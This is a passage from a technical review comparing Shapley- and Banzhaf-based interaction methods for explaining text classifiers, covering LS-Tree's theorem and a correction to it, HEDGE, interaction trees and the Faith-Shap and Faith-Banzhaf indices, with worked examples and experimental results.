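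Chen and Jordan start from the linear case of a theorem that Hammer and Holzman proved in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), and that Patel and colleagues later applied to pairs. If an analyst fits a constant plus one score for each visible word to the classifier's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked texts, again with equal weights, the scores are the Banzhaf values.

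The proof starts from the average error over all the texts, which must be zero because otherwise a different constant would fit better. The average error over the texts that include word i must also be zero, because otherwise a different score for i would fit better. The average error over the texts without i is therefore zero too. So the fit agrees with v on the average output with i visible and on the average output with i masked. The difference between these two averages is both the score of i in the fit and the Banzhaf value of i.

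Theorem 1 of Chen and Jordan extends this to a parse tree by setting two conditions on rules that can score words from an incomplete collection of kept sets. When the collection is complete, the rule must return the Banzhaf values. If someone adds a missing kept set whose output is the sum of its words' scores, the scores must not change. Least squares meets the second condition because adding a data point that lies exactly on the fit doesn't change the fit. Chen and Jordan conclude that LS-Tree is the only rule that meets both conditions.

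On this reading, an LS-Tree score is the Banzhaf value of an imaginary classifier that agrees with the real one on phrases and is additive on everything else. This is a big assumption, because nearly all kept sets lie outside the tree. Chen and Jordan argue that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as an explanation, so it makes sense to start from combinations they can interpret and extrapolate to the rest.

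### A missing constant

As printed in 2019, the theorem fails for a text of two words. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when both words are visible and 0 otherwise. Each word's Banzhaf value is 1/2, because adding it changes the output in one of two cases. The tree's three nodes and the fully masked text cover every possible set of kept words, so by the first condition LS-Tree should also return 1/2. But if each word has the score x, the sum of squares that Chen and Jordan minimise is x² + x² + (1 − 2x)², which is smallest at x = 1/3.

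The discrepancy arises because Hammer and Holzman's linear functions include a constant, which Chen and Jordan leave out of both their regression and their quotation of the 1992 result. Hammer and Holzman's formula approximates this output by −1/4 plus 1/2 for each visible word, with a total squared error of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the fit without a constant. The slip may come from a convention in game theory that an empty group earns nothing, so an additive game has no constant. But the best fit to v doesn't have to be zero for the empty group just because v is. The first step of the proof adjusts the constant, so it doesn't work without one.

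If the fit covers all masked texts, dropping the constant c shifts every word's score by the same amount, 2c/(n+1). For the two words, the shift is −1/6, which turns 1/2 into 1/3. The shift doesn't affect the ranking of the words, but it can change the signs of their scores. For "not bad, not boring", c is −1.275 and the shift is −0.51, so the score of "bad" goes from 0.35 to −0.16.

Adding a constant isn't quite enough to repair the tree version. With two words, three free numbers would then match three outputs exactly, giving 1 for each word and −1 for the constant. The fully masked text also has to enter the fit as a data point, and then the scores come out at 1/2. With both changes, and with the constant included in the outputs added for missing kept sets, the reasoning behind Theorem 1 goes through. For "not bad, not boring" the results are:

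| Method | Each "not" | "Bad" and "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| LS-Tree as printed | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| LS-Tree, repaired | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The repaired scores still miss the Banzhaf values by 0.15, because the tree leaves out half of the masked texts.

Later work got this right. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) includes a new proof of the 1992 result with an explicit constant. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, found a legitimate way to do without one, which is to code a visible word as +1/2 and a masked word as −1/2. Over all masked texts each word's codes then average zero, and a constant would not change the scores. The trick depends on that balance, which the phrases of a tree don't have. (Liu and colleagues describe Hammer and Holzman's result as limited to yes-or-no outputs that never fall when a word is added.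 Their corollary on voting is, but the theorem behind it covers any output.)

Even the repaired version does not satisfy 2-efficiency, which Chen and Jordan list among their reasons for choosing Banzhaf. If "not" and "bad" become one unit, the printed LS-Tree gives the unit about 1.43, while the separate scores add up to 0.73. In the repaired version, the figures are 1.65 and 1.5. The merger removes two single-word nodes from the tree, along with their outputs, which had lowered the phrase's total. In terms of Theorem 1, the merger replaces one imaginary classifier with another, so the Banzhaf axioms don't guarantee that the total stays the same.

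### Interaction scores for phrases

For interactions, Chen and Jordan adapted Cook's distance, a tool that the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977 to measure how much a single data point influences a regression. Cook's method deletes the point, fits again and records how far the coefficients move. In LS-Tree the data points are phrases, and the procedure for one phrase is:

1. Delete all its ancestors, meaning the longer phrases that contain it, and fit the word scores.
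2. Delete the phrase itself as well, and fit again.
3. Measure the difference between the two sets of word scores.

The ancestors must be deleted too because they also contain the phrase's words, so any joint effect of those words would still influence the fit if only the phrase were deleted. The absolute interaction score is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of word scores. The signed score is the total amount by which the word scores rise when the phrase is restored. A single word's signed score is the classifier's output on that word alone, relative to its output on the fully masked text.

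The only ancestor of "not bad" is the full text. Leaving out the full text gives best scores of 0.5 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Leaving out the phrase as well gives −0.5 and −1. Adding the phrase back raises each word's score by 1, so the phrase's signed score is 2 and its absolute score is about 1.41. The signed score of a two-word phrase is always two thirds of its Möbius coefficient, which is 3 here.

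Although LS-Tree is based on Banzhaf values, this is not the Banzhaf interaction index. By Hammer and Holzman's theorem, that index comes from a fit with a term for every pair of words, and LS-Tree's regression has no pair terms.

The Banzhaf index for "not bad", 2.7, also differs from the LS-Tree score because it takes the other words into account. LS-Tree deletes every longer phrase first, so its score depends only on the classifier's outputs when everything outside the phrase is masked. In a 300-word review, LS-Tree would score "not bad" with the other 298 words masked, whatever they were. The Banzhaf index gives almost no weight to that case.

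The signed score can even have the wrong sign. The classifier's output is 1.5 on each of the two phrases and 1.8 on the full text, which is 1.2 less than their sum, so the phrases overlap. Yet the signed score of the top node is +0.46. Before the top node enters the fit, the four word scores add up to only 1.0, because the negative outputs on the single words lower them. The full text's output is above 1.0, so adding the top node raises the word scores. Had that output been exactly 1.0, the signed score would have been zero despite an overlap of 2. In effect, LS-Tree compares a phrase with the sum of its word scores in a poor linear fit, whereas Chen and Jordan aimed to measure the interaction between the phrase's immediate parts. The two are the same for a two-word phrase, up to the factor of two thirds, but they can differ further up the tree.

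The tree also limits which interactions an analyst can measure. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never fails" is not a constituent, because the tree groups "fails" with "to impress". The effect of "never fails" can only be measured at the node for "never fails to impress", where it is combined with the other interactions at that node.

LS-Tree is efficient because the number of classifier runs grows only linearly with the length of the text. Chen and Jordan avoid a complete new regression for each node by working down from the top of the tree and using the Sherman-Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix after one data point is removed. The computation for the regressions then grows with the cube of the number of words. An average IMDB review of about 326 words needs at most about 650 classifier runs, which for a model as large as BERT would take far longer than the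 regressions.

### Experiments on sentiment classifiers

Chen and Jordan used three collections of reviews: SST (single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words on average), IMDB (full film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses, about 136 words). They trained four classifiers on each collection. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for every word and ignores order. The others were a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT. On SST, BERT classified 93 percent of the test sentences correctly and the bag-of-words model 82 percent. For reviews of several sentences, Chen and Jordan parsed each sentence separately, joined the trees under one extra node and ignored interactions between sentences.

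They first measured how far each network was from a linear model, by correlating its LS-Tree word scores with the weights of the bag-of-words model:

| Data | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.465 |
| IMDB | 0.442 | 0.552 | 0.321 |
| Yelp | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.476 |

BERT has the lowest correlation on all three, and Chen and Jordan conclude that it is the most nonlinear. It may well be, but the correlation is weak evidence, because a linear model with different word weights would also correlate poorly with this bag-of-words model.

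They also noticed that a model's word scores can correlate strongly with the linear weights even when the model is nonlinear. For the sentence "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's word scores correlate at 0.938 with the linear weights, yet the strongest interaction is at the node that joins "funny" with "but perilously slight". So they recorded how high in the tree the strongest interactions were. BERT's were the highest on average, which is better evidence of nonlinearity than the correlation, because every phrase in a linear model has an interaction score of zero.

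The next experiment concerned words that signal contrast or reversal, such as "not", "but", "though" and "despite". If a classifier handles "not" properly, the interaction should be at the phrase that contains "not" and what it negates. If the classifier merely treats "not" as a bad sign, the word alone should have a high score. Chen and Jordan divided each score by the same classifier's average over all nodes:

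| Data | Model | Phrase with "not" | "Not" alone | Phrase with "but" | "But" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | CNN | 1.67 | 4.59 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| SST | LSTM | 1.75 | 2.58 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| SST | BERT | 1.71 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| IMDB | CNN | 1.05 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 0.02 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.96 | 3.09 | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| IMDB | BERT | 1.62 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 1.80 |
| Yelp | CNN | 2.29 | 3.47 | 2.45 | 0.93 |
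| Yelp | LSTM | 2.17 | 5.95 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Yelp | BERT | 1.38 | 2.11 | 2.45 | 0.66 |

The scores for "but" are roughly what a linguist would hope for, with the phrase scoring higher than the word alone in every row. For "not", the word alone scores higher than its phrase in eight of the nine rows, and Chen and Jordan suspect that this is because "not" occurs more often in one class of reviews than in the other. They judge BERT best at capturing contrast on SST and IMDB, and note that the CNN and LSTM catch up on Yelp, where they were trained on far more data.

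Dividing by an average complicates these comparisons. BERT's average score on SST is about twice the CNN's (1.238 against 0.634), so the interaction in phrases with "not" is about twice as large in BERT even though the two ratios are nearly equal. The average also mixes single words with phrases, which is why the bag-of-words model averages 0.153 on SST even though all its phrases score zero. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't establish that phrases with "but" have stronger interactions than ordinary phrases.

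"While" can mean either "during the time that" or "whereas", and Chen and Jordan picked three Yelp reviews to see whether the scores separate the two meanings. With BERT, the phrase containing "while" scores 2.17 times the average where it means "whereas", but only 0.06 and 0.08 times the average in the two reviews where it refers to time. Chen and Jordan report the same pattern for the CNN and the LSTM, with scores above average for contrast and below average otherwise. Their LSTM figures don't entirely fit this pattern, because the phrase scores 1.76 times the average in one of the reviews where "while" refers to time. Three reviews are also too few to show whether the scores separate the two meanings in general.

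The last experiment used the interaction scores to detect overfitting, which happens when a model learns patterns in its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Developers usually detect it by setting aside labelled examples. Chen and Jordan found that once a network began to overfit, its interaction scores varied more within new texts than within training texts. They tested the difference with 300 texts from each group, shuffling the groups 50,000 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. For the CNN, LSTM and BERT, the p-value fell below 0.05 at about the time that overfitting set in, so a developer could stop training at that point without any labels for the new texts. However, the experiment included no simpler alternative, such as the spread of the classifier's outputs, so it is unclear how much the interaction scores contribute.

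### No Shapley version for comparison

These experiments do not test whether Banzhaf values are a better choice than Shapley values for text. Chen and Jordan compared four classifiers using one explanation method, without a Shapley baseline. They also did not check how well the word scores predict the classifier's output on masked texts that were not in the tree.

A Shapley version would have been easy to build. Hammer and Holzman quote a 1985 result by Abraham Charnes and colleagues that the Shapley value is also a best linear fit, but with weights that depend on how many words are kept and a requirement that the scores add up exactly to the output on the full text. Chen and Jordan's proof uses a theorem by Ilya Katsev that allows any weights and originally included the same requirement. They dropped the requirement and set all the weights to 1. With Charnes's weights and the requirement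 restored, the seven nodes of "not bad, not boring" give 0.7 and 0.2, the exact Shapley values. The example's symmetry helps, and other sentences would not match as closely. Still, using a tree is no reason to prefer Banzhaf values, and Chen and Jordan had recently worked with colleagues on two Shapley methods for structured data such as text.

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, came closer to such a comparison, for language models that predict the next word. They used a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies, and allowed only kept sets that respect the levels of this tree. Despite its name, SyntaxShap gives all the allowed kept sets equal weight, which is the Banzhaf principle. They kept the top-scoring half of the words in each sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words changed, where a smaller change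 is better. With the model Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap scored between 0.50 and 0.64 on three datasets, and ordinary Shapley values estimated by sampling scored between 0.68 and 0.79. Random scores also beat the sampled Shapley values on all three datasets with Mistral, which makes SyntaxShap's advantage there less impressive. With the older GPT-2, Shapley values did better, scoring 0.25 to 0.28 compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for SyntaxShap. Because SyntaxShap changes both the weights and the kept sets, the experiment can't separate their effects.

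### Parse trees and the classifier's own groupings

LS-Tree takes its phrases from a parser, which builds its tree without using the classifier. In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) object that such a predefined tree may not match the way the classifier combines words. They built trees from interactions measured inside each classifier and scored their agreement with a parser's trees from 0 to 100. For BERT trained on SST sentiment, the agreement was 17.7, hardly better than the 16.3 for random trees. For BERT trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, it was 36.1, compared with 15.1 for random trees.

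So a classifier may follow syntax when its task requires it but largely ignore syntax when judging sentiment, the task on which Chen and Jordan tested LS-Tree. The numbers probably overstate the mismatch, because Zhang and colleagues' trees always join two neighboring pieces, while a parser's trees often join more. But this difference alone is unlikely to explain a score close to the random score.

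More recent work by Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, supports the same conclusion for a different kind of model, one that scores how well a caption matches a medical image. They used a parser to merge words into units such as "saddle embolus", then masked whole units in any combination, whereas LS-Tree keeps one phrase at a time. They tested the explanations by adding and removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and recording how quickly the model's output changed. On captions of fewer than ten words, the merged units did better than the raw word pieces (0.79 against 0.73), though the results varied widely between captions. On captions of more than 30 words, the raw pieces did slightly better.

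Rymarski and colleagues suggest that on long captions the model responds to scattered, medically irrelevant words, and that merging words into units smooths out these responses by design. A doctor may welcome this, but an analyst checking whether the model relies on the right words would want to see those responses, and a fixed parse can hide them.

Chen and Jordan could reasonably defend using the tree because people can interpret a score for "perilously slight" more easily than one for "but slight funny". But when a phrase has a low interaction score, the classifier may be treating its words independently, or it may be combining them with words that the parser put in other phrases. LS-Tree can't distinguish these cases because it never runs the classifier on a combination of words that crosses the parser's boundaries.

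## Hierarchical explanations built on Shapley interactions

LS-Tree cannot isolate "never fails", because the parser it relies on doesn't treat those two words as a phrase. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which builds a tree from the classifier's outputs instead of a parse and can cut a sentence between any two words. HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index to decide where to cut. In practice the Shapley weights have very little influence on the tree, so HEDGE is less of a Shapley counterpart to LS-Tree than its use of the index suggests.

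### How HEDGE builds a tree

HEDGE starts with the whole text as one span and works downwards:

1. For every gap between words in every current span, measure the interaction between the two parts that a cut there would create.
2. Cut at the gap with the lowest interaction.
3. Score the two new spans, and repeat until only single words are left.

The two parts, A and B, count as two players, and so does every other current span. The full Shapley index would need twice as many classifier runs for each additional span. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that words interact mostly with their neighbors, and include only m neighboring spans:

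Interaction of A and B = Σ [t!(m−t)!/(m+1)!] × (discrete derivative of A and B at T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of the m neighbors, and t is the number of spans in T. The output v is the probability of the predicted class. Padding tokens replace the masked words, and everything outside A, B and the neighbors stays masked. The experiments used m = 2, so one score takes 16 classifier outputs. A 20-word sentence needs 190 scores, which take at most 3,040 outputs.

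In the invented example "not bad, not boring", a cut after the first "not" splits the pair "not bad", which has an effect of 3, and the four-word phrase, which has an effect of −1.2. The interaction across that cut is therefore 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. A cut before "boring" also scores 1.8. A cut in the middle keeps both pairs whole and scores −1.2, the lowest of the three, so HEDGE cuts there first and produces the same tree as a parser.

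HEDGE scores each span without using the Shapley index. It runs the classifier on the span alone and subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the predicted class.

### How little the index can change

At the first cut there are no other spans, so the interaction is a single discrete derivative. At the second cut there is one other span, and both the Shapley and the Banzhaf index average the derivatives with that span visible and with it masked. The first two cuts of any text are therefore the same under both indices.

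The weights differ only once a pair has two neighbors:

| Neighbors visible | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Exactly one (two cases) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/4 |

As with single words, the Shapley and Banzhaf scores then differ by one twelfth of the joint effect of all four spans, which is their Möbius coefficient when each span counts as one unit. Suppose this joint effect is +0.3 at one candidate cut and −0.3 at another. Switching from Shapley to Banzhaf then moves the scores of the two cuts by 0.025 in opposite directions, which changes the choice between the cuts only if their Shapley scores were within 0.05 of each other.

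The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf indices would matter more with more neighbors. With m = 4, the Shapley index gives a fifth of its weight to the case where all the neighbors are visible, while the Banzhaf index gives it a sixteenth. Chen and colleagues write that a larger m improves performance but requires more computation.

Restricting the neighbors probably changes the scores far more than switching the index would. Near the bottom of the tree for a 20-word sentence, HEDGE measures the interaction of two words with at most two others visible and the remaining 16 masked. Near the top, the few spans cover the whole text, so the restriction leaves nothing out. This may be why working from the top down succeeds. Chen and colleagues also tried merging words from the bottom up. On "a waste of good performance", that version did not join "waste" and "good" until the last step, while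 the top-down version found "waste of good" as a phrase. They attribute the difference to larger errors at the bottom, which accumulate during merging.

### What the HEDGE experiments tested

Chen and colleagues trained an LSTM, a CNN and BERT on SST and IMDB reviews. BERT was the most accurate, with 92.4 percent on SST and 93.0 percent on IMDB. Their main measure, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the top 20 percent of words as ranked by a method. A higher AOPC is better.

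| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |

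SampleShapley estimates Shapley values from random orders of the words, and KernelSHAP estimates them by regression. Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the probability drops when only that word is removed. HEDGE also ranked first on a second measure, which replaces the highest-scoring words with padding.

These results don't measure how well the interaction index works, because HEDGE ranks words by the classifier's output on each word alone, which doesn't depend on the tree. HEDGE therefore beat the estimated Shapley values using only each word's marginal contribution to an empty text. That contribution has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value and almost none in the Banzhaf value. HEDGE's lead over SampleShapley is small on SST. On IMDB the lead is larger for BERT, but SampleShapley used only 100 samples, few for a review of several hundred words.

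The tree does matter for the third measure, the cohesion score. Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring span from a text, put its words back one by one at random positions, and recorded the fall in probability. For the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, while ACD, an earlier method that merges words upwards using quantities from inside the network, scored 0.015 and 0.038. BERT's spans scored highest, at 0.124 and 0.103. But the cohesion score measures sensitivity to word order, which an interaction index does not, because it leaves every visible word in its place. A classifier that responded to the pair "not" and "bad" anywhere in a text would have a strong interaction between them and a cohesion score of zero.

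In the human evaluation, nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers guessed the LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDB reviews from the word or phrase each method scored highest. They guessed correctly 89 percent of the time with HEDGE, 85 percent with LIME, 82 percent with leave-one-out and 78 percent with SampleShapley. With only 100 reviews, HEDGE's four-point lead over LIME could easily be due to chance. HEDGE also had the advantage of showing phrases of up to five words, while most of the other methods showed single words, although ACD had the same advantage and reached only 68 percent.

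The individual examples are more persuasive. On a positive review containing "never fails", HEDGE detected the interaction between the two words in BERT, which classified the review correctly, but not in the LSTM, which misclassified it.

### Trees that use the size of an interaction

Zhang and colleagues also learn the tree from the classifier, but they build it from the bottom up. For a group of words, they take the Shapley value of the group treated as one unit and subtract the Shapley value that each word has when the rest of the group is absent. For a pair, this is the Shapley interaction index. For a larger group, it is the sum of all the interactions within it, and the *Technical Note* (2020) on this measure points out that positive and negative interactions can cancel.

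At each step, the method merges the two neighboring units whose interaction is largest relative to their own scores and their interactions with the units on either side. It uses absolute values throughout, whereas HEDGE compares signed ones. This turned out to be important in a test with known answers. Zhang and colleagues built 2,048 logical functions of 11 yes-or-no inputs, half of them with AND groups joined by OR, and half with OR groups joined by AND. They counted how many of the groups each method recovered:

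| Method | AND groups found | OR groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| HEDGE | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Merging by signed Shapley interaction | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Merging by absolute Shapley interaction | 61.3% | 61.2% |

Inputs in an OR group, such as two words of praise that are each enough for a positive classification, have a negative interaction score. HEDGE treats the lowest score as the weakest interaction, so it splits the group.

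The Banzhaf index would not have helped. In these functions, whatever other inputs are visible, the discrete derivative is zero or negative for two inputs from the same OR group and zero or positive for two inputs from different groups. Any average of these derivatives with positive weights, including the Banzhaf index, has the same sign.

Zhang and colleagues' method had higher cohesion scores than HEDGE on all five real SST classifiers, by a wide margin for the LSTM (0.036 against 0.004) and a narrow one for BERT (0.037 against 0.033). The 0.033 came from their own version of HEDGE applied to their own BERT, and is about a quarter of the 0.124 that Chen and colleagues had reported.

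### Interactions between distant words

HEDGE and the interaction trees both assume that neighboring units interact most strongly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by looking for distant pairs that interacted more strongly than the neighbors their method had merged. For BERT, they found no such pairs in the first three merges and a rate of 3 percent in the fourth and fifth. For the LSTM, the rate reached 19 percent. The test covers only the strongest pair at each step, so other distant pairs could still interact strongly.

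Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, dropped the assumption that only neighboring groups of words interact and let any two groups merge. In one of their examples, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another and must connect "has a" in one part of the input with "available" in another. They measure an interaction by how much one group's score changes when the other group is removed. They compute the scores with either leave-one-out or LIME.

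With leave-one-out, this is twice the absolute value of the discrete derivative of the two groups, with all other words visible. For two words in a text of n words, the Shapley index gives that one context a weight of 1/(n−1), and the Banzhaf index gives it 1/2ⁿ⁻². Yet with BERT on SST, and padding in place of the top 20 percent of words, the leave-one-out version had an AOPC of 0.590 and the LIME version 0.624, both better than HEDGE's 0.467. The leave-one-out version did worse when it could merge only neighbors.

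Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some of this advantage comes from the test itself. A group's leave-one-out score is the drop in probability when the group is removed, which is nearly what AOPC measures. On SST, even merging words at random did slightly better than plain leave-one-out scores.

More recent evidence partly supports the neighbor assumption. Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, ran six language models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families on all 4,096 masked versions of each of 24 twelve-word sentences. Katar then counted, roughly, the independent patterns of interaction connecting the words on one side of a cut with those on the other. There were fewer when the words were in their normal order than when Katar arranged them at random. Interactions across a cut are thus simpler in normal word order, though not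 necessarily weak.

Katar also found that interactions of three or more words accounted for 14 to 27 percent of the variance in the models' outputs. The unrestricted Shapley and Banzhaf pair scores can differ only through interactions of four or more words, so any difference between them comes from interactions counted in that share.

### Interactions with a direction

A pair score is the same in both directions, but one word can seem to modify another more than the reverse. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) try to measure this difference in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*. They suggest that in a negative review "funny" could influence "not" more than "not" influences "funny". They score the influence of word j on word i as the average change in i's marginal contribution when j is present.

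That difference is the discrete derivative, which doesn't change when i and j trade places. The weights in their formula depend only on the number of visible words, so the exact scores are symmetric too. In their example "you might not buy the ideas", the influence of "not" on "buy" is 0.081 and that of "buy" on "not" is 0.039, but each figure is an estimate from 500 random samples. If single samples vary by about 0.5, a gap of 0.04 is within sampling error.

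The score still differs from the Shapley interaction index because the score's weights rise with the number of visible words. With two other words in the text, the weight is 1/6 when neither is visible, 1/3 when one is, and 1/2 when both are.

Lu and colleagues ranked words by applying PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to the pair scores, and then measured AOPC. On SST with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, their method scored 0.429 and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.085. However, their method reached 0.429 only when random words from the training data replaced the masked ones, and it scored 0.166 with padding. The choice of filler thus mattered more than any plausible change of weights, and no filler was best on both SST and Yelp.

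HEDGE's results also vary greatly between papers. For BERT on SST, after deleting the top 20 percent of words, its AOPC is 0.479 in Chen and colleagues' paper, 0.441 in Ju and colleagues' and 0.065 in Lu and colleagues'. LIME's AOPC is 0.134 in the first paper and 0.558 in the second. Differences of a few hundredths between explanation methods therefore mean little. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, reject deletion tests altogether, because deleting words produces texts unlike any the classifier saw in training.

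*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a method that can measure directional interactions between words. It treats the score that another explanation method gives to word i as the payoff of a game, and computes the Shapley value of word j in that game. Because "not" and "funny" have different payoffs, the effect of "not" on the score of "funny" can differ from the effect of "funny" on the score of "not", even when the Shapley values are calculated exactly.

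### Why Shapley, and who tried Banzhaf

HEDGE, the interaction trees and the asymmetric scores were all introduced without a test of Banzhaf values. Chen and colleagues say they want a measure that accounts for a phrase's context, which the Banzhaf index also does. They cite LS-Tree and object only that it needs a ready-made tree. Lu and colleagues start from the Shapley value and compare their scores with other Shapley-based ones.

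Zhang and colleagues give the fullest argument for the Shapley value. They call it the unique unbiased estimate of a word's contribution because it satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency, and they cite Grabisch and Roubens for these properties. But Grabisch and Roubens also show that the Banzhaf value is unique in the same way, with 2-efficiency in place of efficiency.

In HEDGE, efficiency has no role. The cuts depend on pair scores, which aren't efficient, and the span scores aren't Shapley values. Sikdar and colleagues list HEDGE as satisfying none of the axioms they consider. (They credit LS-Tree with efficiency, which is wrong for the printed version. Its scores for "not bad, not boring" add up to about 1.46, and the output is 1.8.)

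Some trees, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, display the value of every merged unit. If the tree uses Banzhaf values, the value of a merged pair adds no information, because 2-efficiency makes it equal to the sum of its parts' values. The Shapley value of "not bad" does exceed the sum of its two words' Shapley values, but only by 0.2, far less than the pair's interaction of 2.6. Neither kind of tree can therefore replace a separate interaction score.

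Recent work on building trees faster mostly still uses the term "Shapley", but does not always compute Shapley values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, describe a Shapley contribution but compute only the drop in output when a word is removed from the full text, which is leave-one-out. They argue that the contributions to smaller kept sets are already included in those to larger ones. This fails whenever a word's effect depends on which other words are visible, as with "bad" after "not". Their method builds trees several times faster than the LIME version of Ju and colleagues' method. Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, save time by first finding the important position in the text and then the direction in which it interacts, instead of checking every pair. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on financial text, still chooses Shapley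 values for their axioms and suggests hierarchical groups to reduce the computation they require.

Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2025), in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, chose the Banzhaf value because it can be computed one level at a time in a voting system with several levels. A voter's value is the voter's power within a district multiplied by the district's power at the next level. This multiplication is valid because the Banzhaf value treats votes as independent coin tosses, which makes the districts independent of one another. It also requires that exactly one side can win whenever voters split into two groups, so that each district's result is itself a fair coin toss. For 16 voters in a tree with two branches at every node, computing one voter's value then takes four small calculations instead of one over tens of thousands of coalitions.

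Sentences don't meet the second requirement, since the words outside a positive phrase need not be negative. Randolph and colleagues therefore derived a more general formula, which is slower but still much faster than checking every combination. They used it to measure how words influence a sentence's sentiment and judged the results a good approximation to the exact Banzhaf values. The results are only approximate because a sentence's sentiment doesn't always follow from that of its phrases. Their theory also assumes that adding a voter never turns a win into a loss, but adding "not" can make a favorable sentence unfavorable.

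## Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf on a BERT review classifier

A tree can only score groups of words that nest inside one another. Tsai and colleagues' two indices, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, don't use a tree and score every word and every group of words up to a size the analyst chooses. The sum of the scores of all the visible words and groups approximates the classifier's output on any masked version of the text. Scores from the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices can't be used this way.

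### One regression with two sets of weights

Let ℓ be the size of the largest groups in the explanation. The scores minimise

Σ μ(S) × [v(S) − Σ score(T)]²

The outer sum runs over all 2ⁿ kept sets S, and the inner sum over all groups T inside S with at most ℓ words. The empty group also has a score, which is the constant of the fit. With ℓ = 2, the prediction for a text where only "not" and "bad" are visible is the constant, plus a score for each word, plus a score for the pair. The weight μ(S) sets how much an error on S counts. With s for the number of words in S, the two indices use these weights:

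Faith-Banzhaf: μ(S) = 1/2ⁿ for every S

Faith-Shap: μ(S) = (n−1)/[C(n, s) × s × (n−s)] for s from 1 to n−1, and infinite for the full and the fully masked text

An infinite weight forces the fit to match the classifier exactly on that text. With ℓ = 1, the two regressions return the ordinary Banzhaf and Shapley values.

Faith-Banzhaf keeps all the coefficients of the equal-weight polynomial fit from which Patel and colleagues took only those of the largest groups.

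Faith-Shap gives more weight to texts that are nearly intact or nearly empty. A 15-word text has 30 masked versions with exactly one word visible or missing. These versions receive a third of the finite weight in Faith-Shap, but less than 0.1% of the weight in Faith-Banzhaf.

For ℓ = 2, the general formulas in the paper simplify. Each word and each pair keeps its own Möbius coefficient in full. The coefficient of a larger group, with t words, goes to the words and pairs inside it in these shares:

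| Index | Share for each word | Share for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf | −(t−2)/2ᵗ⁻¹ | 1/2ᵗ⁻² |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t−2)/[t(t+1)] | 6/[t(t+1)] |

The individual words' scores are negative because they offset the pair scores, which alone would make the prediction too high on most masked texts.

### "Not bad, not boring" with pair scores

The invented classifier for "not bad, not boring" has one coefficient above order two, the −1.2 for all four words. Faith-Banzhaf gives −1/4 of this coefficient to each word and 1/4 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10. The table compares the results with those of the other indices. Its last two columns treat each set of scores as a prediction of the classifier's output, for the full text (true output 1.8) and for all 16 masked versions, weighted equally.

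| Index | Each "not" | Each adjective | "Not bad" | Prediction for full text | Faithfulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 5.40 | below 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 2.70 | 6.60 | below 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.50 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 92% |
| n-Shapley | −0.20 | −0.70 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 96% |
| Faith-Shap | −0.26 | −0.76 | 2.64 | 1.80 | 96% |
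| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.20 | −0.70 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 98% |

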